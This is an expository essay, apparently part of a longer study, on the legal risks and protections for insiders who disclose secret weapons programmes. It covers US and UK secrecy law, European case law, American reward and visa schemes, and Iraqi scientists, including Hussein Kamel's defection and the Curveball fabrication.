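The main legal risk for an American with a security clearance who discloses secrets is the Espionage Act of 1917. Section 793 of the US criminal code, which comes from that law, makes it a crime to wilfully give national defence information to anyone not entitled to receive it, whether a newspaper or a spy, with up to ten years in prison for each count. Section 794 covers giving such information to a foreign government with intent or reason to believe that it will harm the United States or help another country, and allows life imprisonment and in some cases death.

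America's Espionage Act has no public-interest defence. Samuel Morison, a naval intelligence analyst, gave a British magazine satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier and argued that the public ought to see them. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1988. Motive is not part of the offence, so jurors may never hear about it. When Daniel Ellsberg stood trial in 1973 for copying the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam war, the judge would not let him explain why he had done it. The case collapsed because of government misconduct. Motive can still affect the sentence. Daniel Hale, who leaked documents about drone killings, received 45 months in 2021.

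US Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal violations of law. This resembles Germany's exemption for illegal state secrets, but it restricts officials and gives no defence to someone who publishes wrongly classified information. An American in the nerve agent engineer's position could go to prison for telling a newspaper about a crime, even if the crime was real.

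Congress has created authorised channels instead. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, employees and contractors of intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to Congress in the following steps:

1. The insider reports to an inspector general, an internal watchdog with some independence from the agency.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
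3. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees.
4. If it does not, the insider may contact the committees directly, but must first tell the agency head and follow instructions on how to do it securely.

An "urgent concern" includes a serious breach of the law in an intelligence activity, but not a disagreement over policy. Outside the intelligence agencies, most federal employees can take classified evidence of wrongdoing to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblower complaints. These statutes do not authorise disclosure to foreign governments or treaty inspectorates, so the engineer could not lawfully take classified proof to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

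The third step depends on the cooperation of the person the insider may be accusing, and the fourth reveals the insider to that person. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Donald Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress after Justice Department lawyers advised that it was not an urgent concern. Congress received it only after a public dispute, and Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

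Protection against retaliation came late and remains incomplete. A 2012 presidential directive banned reprisals against intelligence employees, including revoking a security clearance, but did not cover contractors such as Snowden. Congress extended the protection to contractors in 2018. Insiders who suffer reprisals can appeal to inspectors general and a review panel, but these are part of the executive branch, and insiders generally cannot sue.

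The inspectors general have also become less secure. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the one at the Defense Department, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. In May 2025 an intelligence employee filed a complaint through this channel against the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard. Her office called it baseless, and it may have been. But it reached senior members of Congress only in February 2026, after months of argument over how to handle such secret material, even though the 1998 law sets deadlines in days.

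Snowden's critics say he should have used these channels. He says he raised his concerns with colleagues and superiors, but the NSA found only one relevant email, a question about legal training material. The channels were also badly suited to his complaint, because they work much less well against something the government has approved than against something hidden from it. The intelligence committees already knew about the collection of Americans' phone records, and a secret court had approved it. In 2015 a public appeals court ruled that the statute the government relied on had never authorised the collection, but the lawsuit was possible only because of Snowden's disclosure.

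The case for secrecy is stronger for the rest of what Snowden took. The House Intelligence Committee reported in 2016 that he had taken more than 1.5 million documents, and that most had nothing to do with privacy but concerned military and intelligence programmes of interest to adversaries. Snowden's supporters dispute much of that report, and he gave the documents to journalists to select from rather than publishing them himself. But if the law protected the whole transfer because one programme was illegal, any employee who found such a programme could disclose every other secret he had access to.

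### Britain, Strasbourg and the Tshwane Principles

British law has lower penalties than American law but is nearly as strict. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, members of the intelligence services commit a crime by disclosing anything about their work without authority, even if the disclosure does no harm. For other officials and contractors with defence information, prosecutors must show that the disclosure was damaging. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

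David Shayler, a former officer of the domestic intelligence service MI5, gave documents to a newspaper in 1997 and argued that he had acted in the public interest. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in 2002 that the Official Secrets Act allowed no such defence. The judges thought this was compatible with free expression because Shayler could have gone to a staff counsellor, the police or a minister, or asked for permission to publish and challenged a refusal in court. He received six months in prison. British employment law also withholds whistleblower protection from anyone who commits a crime by making the disclosure.

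In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended a public-interest defence and an independent commissioner to investigate complaints. Parliament included neither in the National Security Act 2023. That law allows life imprisonment for disclosing protected information for, on behalf of or to benefit a foreign power, if the purpose is prejudicial to Britain. Its definition of a foreign power covers governments and ruling parties but does not mention international organisations. A British engineer who wrote to an international inspectorate would therefore be at less risk under the 2023 Act than under the Official Secrets Act 1989.

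The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg is more generous. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), it set out six questions for deciding whether a state may punish a whistleblower:

- Did the person have another effective channel?
- Was the information of public interest?
- Was it authentic?
- Did the person act in good faith?
- Did the public interest outweigh the harm?
- How severe was the punishment?

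The court applied this test to an intelligence officer in *Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2013). Constantin Bucur had found signs that his service was illegally tapping the phones of journalists and politicians, and played recordings at a press conference. A Romanian court gave him a two-year suspended sentence. The Strasbourg judges found that this violated his freedom of expression, partly because no internal channel was likely to work. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), a case about leaked tax documents, the court confirmed the test and accepted that whistleblowers may expose matters of public concern even if nobody broke the law.

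The court treated weapons designs differently in *Hadjianastassiou v. Greece* (1992), where an air force officer had given a private company technical information about a guided missile. It held that Greece could punish him because the disclosure might reveal what the country was working on and how far it had got. The officer was not exposing wrongdoing, so the judgment does not decide what would happen to someone who revealed a banned missile. The court is also slow, and an insider may have served the whole sentence before it rules.

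The Tshwane Principles of 2013 go further than any of these laws, though they bind no government. They list the wrongdoing that officials should be able to report, including crimes, human rights violations and dangers to public health, and treat motive as irrelevant. Under the Principles, officials should normally go first to an internal or independent oversight body. They may go public if that body fails to act effectively, if no such body exists, if they reasonably fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence, or if there is a serious and imminent danger to life or the environment. They should disclose only what is reasonably necessary. Even officials who break these rules should have a public-interest defence in court.

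The list does not name breaches of arms control treaties, so an insider would have to present a secret weapon as a crime or a danger to health. That would be easy for nerve agent in a city, but harder for a missile that exceeds an agreed range. Governments that worry about their secrets may find the limit on how much to disclose the most useful part. Mirzayanov kept to something like that limit when he described a new nerve agent without publishing its formula. Vanunu's photographs gave the *Sunday Times* evidence it could check, and he might well have had trouble convincing anyone without them. He would have had a weaker case for publishing the process diagrams that guards later found in his cell, because by then the world already knew what Dimona was for.

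## American laws offering money and residence for weapons information

The United States was offering rewards for information about hidden nuclear weapons three years before Melman published his plan for inspection by the people. Congress later created special visas for Soviet weapons scientists and for informants, and the Senate twice voted to do the same for Iraqi scientists. These measures could help some of the insiders whom refugee law doesn't cover. But nearly all the measures let officials refuse the reward or visa, and an insider who has already handed over the information can do little about a refusal.

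### The Atomic Weapons Rewards Act

In July 1955 the US Congress passed the *Atomic Weapons Rewards Act of 1955*. It promised up to $500,000 for original information that led the government to an atomic weapon, or material for one, smuggled into the United States or made there illegally. Information about attempts to do either also qualified.

Until 1974, an informant who reported stolen plutonium could get a reward under the law only if the government recovered it. That year Congress removed this condition and extended the rewards to information about conspiracies and illegal exports. In *AEC Omnibus Legislation* (1974), John Erlewine, the general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the wider law would help to discourage theft. This is Melman's argument that people will not start a conspiracy if they expect someone to talk. But the reward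 deters conspirators only if they and their staff have heard of it.

Congress has never raised the $500,000 cap set in 1955. Consumer prices are now about twelve times as high, so a cap of the same value would be about $6m today. $500,000 might still tempt a technician, but it may replace no more than a few years of a senior engineer's pay.

The *Atomic Weapons and Special Nuclear Materials Rewards Act* in the U.S. Code, as the amended law is now called, states that an informant "shall be rewarded". This sounds like a right to payment, but the law sets no minimum. The Justice Department's *Atomic Weapons and Special Nuclear Materials Rewards Regulations* (1982), in the Code of Federal Regulations, set out how a claim proceeds:

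1. The attorney general sends it to a committee of three senior Justice Department officials or their delegates.
2. The committee consults the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Energy, and normally has 60 days to recommend an amount.
3. The attorney general decides whether to pay and how much. The president must approve any reward of $50,000 or more.
4. If the informant is foreign, the attorney general, the secretary of state and the head of the intelligence community jointly decide whether to admit them to the United States.
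5. The CIA pays the reward out of intelligence funds.

The size of the reward depends on the quantity and danger of the material, how hard the information was to get and how good it was. An informant whose claim fails is entitled to hear the reasons, as far as national security allows, but cannot challenge them. No court may review the attorney general's decision. Congress added this bar in 1974 to keep judges out of decisions left to the attorney general's discretion, according to the committee report in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Enrolled Bill S. 3669* (1974).

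The regulations also define "original information" strangely. They sensibly require the informant to be the first to supply it to the federal government, but the informant must also have "created or compiled" it through their own skill and judgment. An accountant who uncovered a smuggling ring from invoices would clearly qualify, but a guard who simply saw the plutonium might not, even though the guard's evidence could be better.

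A foreign informant and their immediate family may receive permanent residence despite the ordinary immigration rules. The clause was progressive for 1955, five years before Clark and Sohn's revised edition and decades before the Model Convention, which left relatives out. But the clause applies only to information "leading to an award", so the government must first decide that the informant has earned a reward, which would have been too slow for someone in Vanunu's position.

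### Why a foreign programme falls outside it

The Act covers nuclear weapons and material that enter the United States, are made or acquired there, or leave it. An engineer who reveals a secret enrichment plant in another country therefore gets nothing under the Act unless the case has one of these links to the United States. The Act does not cover chemical or biological weapons. Recent proposals to reward reports of smuggled AI chips similarly focus on goods leaving the country.

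Eligibility for a reward can be arbitrary, as the case of Dimona shows. In the 1960s roughly 100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium went missing from a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. Some CIA officials suspected that it had gone to Israel, but nobody has proved this. A Dimona worker who could prove it after 1974 could have claimed a reward for exposing an illegal export, but one who revealed only the underground plutonium plant could not.

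There seems to be no public record of the government ever paying a reward under the Act. According to the 1974 committee report, nobody applied for one in the Act's first 19 years. Ten years later, the CIA circulated proposed rules for making payments with a memo (CIA, 1984), but it has withheld the rules, and the memo mentions no claim. A secret payment would be hard to detect, since the money comes from intelligence funds. Still, the lack of applications over those 19 years suggests that potential informants either did not exist or did not know about the offer.

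### The CIA's hundred places

The CIA can admit people with information about programmes anywhere in the world. A 1949 law lets the CIA director, the attorney general and the head of the immigration service jointly admit a foreigner and their immediate family for permanent residence. According to a CIA draft history, they must find that this serves national security or is essential to the intelligence mission. In a memo for the House Armed Services Committee, the CIA (1949) stressed that the power was unrelated to humanitarian plans for refugees.

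Under the U.S. Code (2019), the people admitted become permanent residents "without regard to their inadmissibility under the immigration or any other laws", so refugee law's exclusion of people suspected of serious crimes does not bar them. The power can also protect people who arguably should not be protected. One known beneficiary was Mykola Lebed, a wartime Ukrainian nationalist leader whom the immigration service had wanted to deport in the early 1950s.

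The law is still in force, with a limit of 100 people a year, including relatives. If every insider brought a household the size of Alibek's, the quota would cover 20 insiders. That is probably enough for ordinary intelligence work, since few people with such valuable information defect in a given year, but it would not be enough if a collapsing state suddenly released hundreds of weapons scientists. The CIA does not publish how many places it uses.

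The CIA can also pay sources without using the 1955 Act. Shahram Amiri, an Iranian nuclear researcher, disappeared on a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia in 2009 and turned up in the United States. American officials told reporters that he had been an informant and that the CIA had promised him about $5m. He had left his wife and young son in Iran, and the officials thought he feared for them. He returned in July 2010, saying that American agents had kidnapped him, and Iran hanged him in 2016. If the officials' account is right, a promise of about ten times the 1955 Act's maximum did not keep him in the United States while his family remained in Iran.

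### Visas for Soviet scientists

The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act, *Public Law 102-509* (1992), offered visas to up to 750 scientists and engineers from the former Soviet Union with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other advanced technology. Spouses and children did not count towards the limit. The law also removed the usual need for a job offer, according to an immigration service memo, *Sunset of Soviet Scientist Classification* (1996), published by the American Immigration Lawyers Association.

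The scientists did not have to reveal anything or show that they were in danger. The main purpose was to keep their skills away from governments that might want to buy them. The offer was more predictable than a reward for information, because applicants could know in advance whether they had the right expertise. However, the government might admit 750 experts without learning about any secret laboratories.

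The government was slow to put the law into practice. The immigration service's interim rule took effect on 19 October 1995, according to the Federal Register (1995), nearly three years after Congress had acted. An unemployed weapons designer who needed to leave Russia in 1993 could not have relied on the programme. It expired a year after the interim rule took effect, before the final rule published in the Federal Register came into force in February 1997.

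Congress revived the scheme in 2002 and raised its limit from 750 to 950 places by amending the *Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992*. The small increase suggests that scientists had used most of the original places, since Congress would otherwise have had little reason to add more. New regulations followed only in April 2005 (Federal Register, 2005), and the scheme lapsed again the next year.

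### The S visa and Rewards for Justice

Congress created the S visa in 1994 for foreigners who help the authorities against criminals and terrorists. It now allows up to 200 people a year with information about criminal organisations and 50 with information about terrorism. Their spouses, parents and children of any age can come too, and don't count toward the quotas. A law enforcement agency has to apply on the informant's behalf, so an insider abroad cannot apply directly. Agencies have used far fewer places than the quotas allow, and hardly any of those for terrorism.

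An S visa could work for someone who exposes a private smuggling network. Someone who exposes a government weapons laboratory would find it harder to qualify, because such a laboratory is not normally a criminal organisation under American law. The S visas reserved for terrorism informants also require that the informant be eligible for a payment under Rewards for Justice, the State Department's reward programme.

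Rewards for Justice dates from 1984 and pays much more than the 1955 Act, usually up to $25m. It has paid over $250m to more than 125 people, including $30m to the man who revealed where Saddam Hussein's two sons were hiding in 2003. The State Department advertises the offers in many languages and can relocate informants and their families. The payments show that the government will sometimes pay foreign informants large sums. They are weaker evidence about rewards for weapons information, because the best-known rewards were for finding wanted men, where an arrest or a body shows whether the tip was true.

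The programme can cover some weapons work abroad. Since 1994 its legal definition of international terrorism has included acts that substantially help a state without nuclear weapons to acquire a bomb or uninspected material for one. However, the main categories of reward require an act against an American person or American property, and a hidden enrichment plant may not have harmed anyone yet. More recent additions also cover financial networks that support North Korea. An engineer in a secret laboratory would need a lawyer to work out whether any of these provisions applied, and would have difficulty consulting one.

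| Measure | Money | Places | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 Act | Up to $500,000 | No quota; immediate family may come | In force; no known payment |
| CIA admission power | None under this law | 100 a year, including family | In force; use not public |
| Soviet Scientists Immigration Act | None | 750, later 950, plus spouses and children | Expired |
| S visa | None under this law | 250 a year, plus family | In force; quota largely unused |
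| Rewards for Justice | Usually up to $25m | Relocation possible | In force; over $250m paid |
| Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act | None | 500, plus relatives | Never became law |

### The Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act

The Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act was the closest Congress came to a law designed for insiders in one foreign weapons programme. Senators Joseph Biden and Arlen Specter sponsored it in 2002, when UN inspectors were returning to Iraq and wanted to question its scientists. According to Fox News, Biden argued that the United States owed it to its own people to try to disarm Iraq peacefully. The Senate passed the bill by voice vote in November, just before adjourning for the year, but the House of Representatives had only one session left and did not pass it.

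The sponsors tried again in 2003. In the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003* (2003), Senator Patrick Leahy said that Iraqi scientists had refused to speak to inspectors without a government representative present, and that many people thought they feared execution. He expected many of them to qualify for asylum without a new visa, but a recent law had accidentally removed the fees that paid for processing asylum and refugee cases. He therefore argued for a separate visa partly because the ordinary system was no longer reliable.

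The U.S. Senate's *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003* (2003), in the version that passed, offered 500 places to people who had ever worked on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction or the means to deliver them. Applicants needed "critical and reliable" information and had to be willing to give it to the American government. They also had to face danger as a result, and their admission had to serve the public interest or national security.

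The bill covered a scientist's spouse, parents, and sons and daughters, married or not, as well as any "other relative" whom the attorney general accepted. None of these relatives counted towards the 500 places. Ordinary asylum would have left out a married daughter or a brother, either of whom Iraq's security police could have arrested in the scientist's place.

In return, scientists had to truthfully disclose everything they knew about the weapons programmes. They had to report their whereabouts, avoid any conviction for a crime that carried a year or more in prison, and obey any other conditions the attorney general imposed. They also had to waive most of their rights to contest removal from the United States. They could still object that they would face persecution or torture if sent home, an important exception for anyone who had informed on Saddam Hussein.

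Under the bill described in *US hopes to lure Iraqi scientists* (Agres, 2003), weapons scientists willing to share information would first enter on a temporary visa, and the attorney general could later make them permanent residents if they had met all the conditions. The article overstated this, reporting that the bill would grant permanent residence to any such scientist. The bill gave the attorney general "unreviewable discretion" over whether a scientist qualified, who counted as a relative, whether to admit that relative and whether anyone could stay permanently.

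The duty of full disclosure could also put honest insiders at risk when officials were wrong, because the visa depended on officials believing the applicant. In early 2003, American officials were convinced that Iraq had active weapons programmes, but invading forces found no stockpiles. If a chemist had truthfully said that his laboratory stopped making nerve agent in 1991, officials might have decided that he had no critical information, or that he was hiding something and had broken the conditions of his visa. A chemist who falsely reported a secret factory would have looked more cooperative, at least until someone visited the site.

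No senator spoke against the bill when it passed in 2003, and most of the doubts came from outside the Senate. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, did not want his inspections to become a channel for defection. Admitting hundreds of people who knew how to make weapons was also a security risk, because some might be loyal to Baghdad or lying. The sponsors addressed this risk by giving the attorney general discretion, which let officials refuse anyone they distrusted.

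The Senate approved the bill unanimously on 20 March 2003, the day after the United States attacked Iraq. The inspectors had already left, so the bill could no longer serve its main purpose of helping them avert a war. It might still have helped scientists who feared reprisals after the invasion, but the House never voted on it.

### What a discretionary promise is worth

An insider has the most bargaining power before giving up the information. Afterwards, the government has what it wanted, while the insider may have lost their job and country. A guaranteed promise is therefore worth more than one that officials can later refuse to carry out.

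The decision rule can show how much an insider's doubt reduces the value of a safeguard. In the earlier example, moving the family to safety cut the insider's expected loss from $1.5m to $0.3m. If the insider thinks there is only a 50% chance that officials will admit the family, the expected loss is $0.9m, halfway between the two. This doubt halves the safeguard's value, even if the government intends to keep its promise.

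Requiring several officials to agree makes this worse. If three officials must all approve and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so, the chance of approval is 0.8³, or about 51%. Officials talk to one another and usually want the same informant, so the true figure would probably be higher, but an engineer in a foreign laboratory has no way to estimate it.

American courts will not enforce the government's promises to its spies. In *Tenet v. Doe* (2005), a foreign diplomat and his wife said that the CIA had persuaded them to spy for the United States by promising them financial and personal security for life. The agency resettled them and paid them a stipend, which it phased out as the husband's salary rose. When he lost his job in 1997, the agency refused to resume the payments. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the couple could not sue, because a trial would expose the secret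 relationship. It relied on an 1876 decision about a Civil War spy and did not decide whether the CIA had broken its promise.

The government has a reason to treat informants well, because word that it had betrayed one could discourage others. Secrecy weakens this incentive, since insiders abroad rarely hear how the CIA treated earlier sources. It also means the agency gets little credit when it keeps its promises. Rewards for Justice has an advantage because it publishes its reward totals and has occasionally held public ceremonies where the recipients wore masks.

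Officials need some discretion, because an automatic right to a visa would attract people who make up stories about secret factories, and foreign intelligence services would try to use it to send agents. But most of these risks are reasons to check people before making them an offer. The government could decide on admission first, put the terms in writing and bring the person's family out before detailed questioning begins. It would sometimes give residence to someone whose information turned out to be disappointing, but this approach would have removed Alibek's reason for refusing the first American offer.

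## Iraq: interviews abroad, safety for families and a false report

A defector from Saddam Hussein's Iraq said that the country's banned weapons no longer existed, but by 2003 the American government was relying on an asylum seeker who had made up claims about new ones. A few months before the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the power to take Iraqi scientists and their families abroad for interviews, but the inspectors never used it.

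### What Hussein Kamel disclosed

Hussein Kamel (also spelled Kamil) fled to Jordan on 8 August 1995. He was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had been responsible for developing and making Iraq's banned weapons, according to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, from Britain's Iraq Inquiry. His brother, their wives (both daughters of Saddam) and their children went with him. He therefore started out with the protection for his family that Alibek had insisted on for his own.

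On 22 August Kamel spent about three hours in Amman with Rolf Ekeus and two other officials. Ekeus headed UNSCOM, the UN commission that was disarming Iraq, and its *Note for the File* records the conversation. Kamel said that Iraq had developed its uranium centrifuges at a site called Rashdiyah and had named a different site "to divert attention". He confirmed that Iraq had fitted about 25 missile warheads with biological agents. He said the Special Guards were hiding two missile launchers and a set of computer disks about the nuclear programme. He also said that engineers had put the nerve agent VX into bombs at the end of the war with Iran. The United Nations' *Security Council Briefed by Chief UN Weapons Experts* (2003) shows that Iraq was still denying this in January 2003.

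Kamel's departure also frightened the Iraqi government into making its own disclosures. It could not know what he would say, so it hurried to disclose the information first and blame him for hiding it. On 20 August, two days before the interview, Iraqi officials took inspectors to a farm that supposedly belonged to his family. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported that the buildings held more than a hundred metal trunks and boxes, with documents on every category of weapon. Kamel told Ekeus that the idea that he had hidden them was a joke. A secret informant who stayed in the job would not have caused this panic, because the government would not have known it had a leak.

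UNSCOM later told the Security Council that its eight years of work fell into two parts, before and after Kamel left, according to FAIR's *Star witness on Iraq said weapons were destroyed*. In PNNL's oral history *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an IAEA inspector says his team made progress on the centrifuge programme only after August 1995. Until then, Iraq had mostly sent people who had been briefed to talk but did not understand the work.

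Kamel was not reliable about everything. When the IAEA's representative asked about a crash programme in 1990 to make a bomb from uranium under international safeguards, he replied, "no, not true". Iraq had just admitted to the programme, and Squassoni (2003), in *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress, lists it among the inspectors' findings. Kamel had been in charge of weapons production at the time, which gave him a reason to deny it. He was more useful on a faxed letter about the nuclear programme, supposedly written to him. He said it was false and full of mistakes, which supported the inspectors' earlier conclusion that it was a fake.

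Near the end of the interview he said he had ordered the destruction of all Iraq's chemical weapons, and that its biological, missile and nuclear weapons were gone too. Iraq had kept blueprints, moulds and the two launchers, and he described keeping them as a first step towards returning to production. UNSCOM did not publish the record of the interview. When *Newsweek* revealed its contents shortly before the 2003 invasion, a CIA spokesman called the story "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue", according to Democracy Now!'s *Top Iraqi defector says Iraq destroyed*.

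American and British leaders had cited Kamel's defection as proof of how much Iraq could hide. They should also have told their audiences that he thought the weapons no longer existed. They had some reason to discount that claim, because a statement from 1995 could not show what Iraq had done since, and Kamel himself had said that Iraq wanted to be able to restart its programmes. But investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found that he had been broadly right about the weapons.

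### Kamel's return

Kamel was safe in Jordan but had little to do, because Iraqi exile groups did not want him as a leader. According to Asia Times' *Selective reading and choice friends* (2003), he and his brother returned to Iraq in early 1996 after pleas from their family and assurances from Baghdad. Gunmen killed both men within days. By most accounts, their father and other relatives died in the same attack.

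The brothers had brought out their wives and children, but the relatives who stayed behind could still draw them home. A safeguard that covers only a household leaves the government able to apply pressure through other relatives. Any Iraqi scientist whom inspectors approached seven years later presumably knew what had happened to the country's most senior defector and how little the government's assurances had been worth.

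### The right to take scientists abroad

UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998. Inspections resumed in November 2002 under Security Council Resolution 1441, which gave new powers to the IAEA and to UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor. Both could interview any Iraqi inside or outside the country, and they alone decided whether an Iraqi official could be present, as UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) explains. They could also help interviewees and their relatives travel abroad. This was a weaker version of what Clark and Sohn had proposed for informants, but it was binding on Iraq.

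Inspectors knew how valuable one well-placed person could be. In the PNNL oral history, a former inspector remembers an Iraqi centrifuge design that some of the world's best experts could not understand. The official Iraq originally assigned to the subject used to sweat when he began to recite the party line. Iraq took two years to produce the man who knew the answer, and he cleared up the problem in about five minutes.

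The resolution left out most of what a scientist would have needed to know before agreeing to an interview abroad. TIME's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad* notes that the resolution gave no guidelines on where the interviews would take place, how families would leave Iraq or what would happen if they asked for asylum. It also didn't define who counted as family. Cyprus, where UNMOVIC had a base, agreed to host interviews but refused to grant asylum to the scientists or their relatives. Britain and the United States had offered to take them.

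In principle, the Refugee Convention's ban on sending people back to persecution would have given a scientist in Cyprus some protection. But few people would leave Baghdad with their children if their safety depended on a legal argument they might have to make after they arrived. They needed to know which country would accept them, and preferably to have a document from it, before they told anyone they were willing to go. A separate American visa bill would have met part of this need if Congress had passed it.

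Hans Blix, who headed UNMOVIC, was wary of taking people abroad for interviews. "We are not going to abduct anybody," TIME quotes him as saying. "And we're not serving as a defection agency." The Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003* quotes a November 2002 press conference at which he called defectors a very important source of information. But he worried about how to take people abroad if the Iraqi government did not want them to leave.

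Blix had another good reason to be cautious, because Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* concedes that help from a few governments had created a strong perception that UNSCOM was not independent. If UNMOVIC had resettled weapons scientists in the United States, it would have revived the accusation and could have lost the cooperation it needed for the rest of its work.

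However, an invitation forced each scientist to choose in front of the security police. Anyone who accepted showed that they had something to say, or at least that they wanted to leave. The inspectors might have reduced this risk by summoning a long list of people with their families, including many who probably knew nothing useful. Being on the list would then have revealed little about anyone, much as Szilard's decoy bombs would have given informants an excuse. But this would have put pressure on people who wanted to stay at home, and Iraq could have refused to send them.

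### Fifty-four requests

UNMOVIC first asked for private interviews in Baghdad. The running totals come from UNMOVIC's own reports, Blix's *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (2003) and the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

| Date in 2003 | People asked so far | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 11 | None accepted |
| 28 February | 28 | None accepted at first; three later changed their minds |
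| 7 March | 38 | 10 accepted |
| 18 March, when inspectors left | 54 | 14 interviews held |

On 28 January, IAEA (2003) counted 16 interview requests and UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says* counted 13, but both reported that no private interview had taken place. That week, one person came to the hotel with an Iraqi official and insisted on keeping him as a witness. Later, people agreed to come alone but wanted to record the conversation. In March, a joint update on the IAEA website counted nine private interviews since 28 February and five that had failed over such conditions.

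On 20 January Iraq promised to "encourage" people to accept private interviews. The first three changed their minds just before the next round of high-level talks in February. Of the ten who had accepted by 7 March, seven did so in the final week, when an American attack looked close. The government had probably decided that it needed some private interviews and let people know, since so many scientists are unlikely to have lost their fear independently in the same few days. If so, the scientists who accepted were following instructions just as the earlier refusers had, and nobody could be sure that they were speaking freely. Blix told the Security Council that it was difficult to rule out undue influence inside Iraq.

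The IAEA had a similar experience with the nuclear scientists. According to its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003), the agency interviewed 17 people at places of its own choosing. They first demanded an Iraqi observer and then a tape recorder, and only two spoke alone and unrecorded. Most of the interviews still helped significantly. The agency also interviewed three Iraqi exiles outside the country, but they had left Iraq earlier by other means.

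Nobody left Iraq to be interviewed. On 7 March Blix said that he intended to ask for interviews abroad shortly, but 11 days later his inspectors were gone. The IAEA had got further, having identified the people it wanted and settled the location and the guarantees of asylum, but it had not started the interviews. The power to protect insiders therefore existed for four months without protecting anyone, so the case does not show whether scientists would have talked once their families were safe.

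### Why they said so little

Most of the Iraqi scientists refused to meet inspectors alone, and those who did revealed no hidden weapons. Fear is a good explanation for the refusals. Iraqi representatives had visibly intimidated people during interviews in the 1990s, and a scientist interviewed in private could not prove to the security police what he had said. That also explains the demand for tape recorders, since a recording might protect an innocent chemist from his own government and from inspectors who misquoted him.

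Concern for relatives added to the fear. The IAEA inspector in the PNNL oral history says that he never had much faith in interviews abroad, because people "would leave their whole family behind". He had a point, even though Resolution 1441 covered family members, because no inspectorate was going to fly out a scientist's parents, brothers, cousins and in-laws. Kamel's case suggested that any of them could become a target or a lure.

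A few people may have had ordinary reasons for refusing. The same inspector remembers an Iraqi who did not want to talk to him. Iraqi officials apologised and seemed keen for the meeting to happen. When the two men finally met, the Iraqi berated him throughout. The inspector concluded that the anger was honest and had nothing to do with concealment.

The simplest explanation for why the interviews revealed no secret arsenal is that Iraq no longer had one. The end of Saddam Hussein's rule was something of a test of this. In June 2003 Blix hoped that witnesses "should no longer be inhibited to reveal what they know", as UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003) reports. By the middle of May, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, numerous detained scientists and officials had already been questioned without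 producing any important leads. This early result was not conclusive, because detained people have new reasons to stay quiet, such as fear of prosecution. But the American-led Iraq Survey Group then spent more than a year interviewing people and searching sites, and it found no stockpiles either.

Fear probably explains why Iraqi scientists would not be interviewed alone, and the absence of weapons explains why they had so little to reveal. In early 2003 it was easy to mistake these refusals for evidence of hidden weapons. Chemists with and without secrets would both have refused, because they feared the same police. If the two groups are about equally likely to refuse, a refusal is almost no evidence either way.

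Truthful denials also lost their value after Kamel's defection exposed years of Iraqi lying. UN inspectors then increasingly expected Iraq to prove that it had nothing left. UNMOVIC later called proving a negative "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections". As with the American visa bill, a dramatic lie could look more helpful than the truth, particularly if the person telling it was already abroad.

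### Curveball's story

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi arrived in Munich in November 1999 and applied for asylum. He told Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, that he was a chemical engineer and had helped design germ weapons plants mounted on trucks. He also said that an accident at one of the plants had killed 12 people. American officials knew him by the code name Curveball. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) uses declassified records and the memoirs of officials involved to trace his story from Germany to the Security Council.

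The BND passed the story to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which shared it with the CIA. Curveball spoke in a mixture of English and Arabic, the BND wrote down his answers in German, and the DIA translated the German into English. The Germans would not give the Americans the original transcripts or let them question him. The WMD Commission (Silberman-Robb) found that the DIA had sent out almost 100 reports based on his claims between January 2000 and September 2001. American analysts therefore had a large body of detailed and mostly consistent material from one man they had never met.

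The story was clever because it explained why nobody had found the factories. A factory on a truck could drive away before inspectors arrived, which also made the claim very hard to disprove.

### The warnings

The only American who met Curveball before the war was a Defense Department doctor on loan to the CIA, who saw him in May 2000. The doctor thought Curveball had a hangover and might be an alcoholic, and was not sure Curveball was who he said he was. He was also surprised that Curveball spoke English, because the Germans had said he could not.

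The WMD Commission describes several further warnings. In 2001 the BND reported that it was having trouble controlling its source and sometimes finding him. Satellite images showed a wall blocking the route he said the trucks took in and out of the site. Analysts supposed that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service told the CIA that some of the source's behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it still thought much of his reporting was true.

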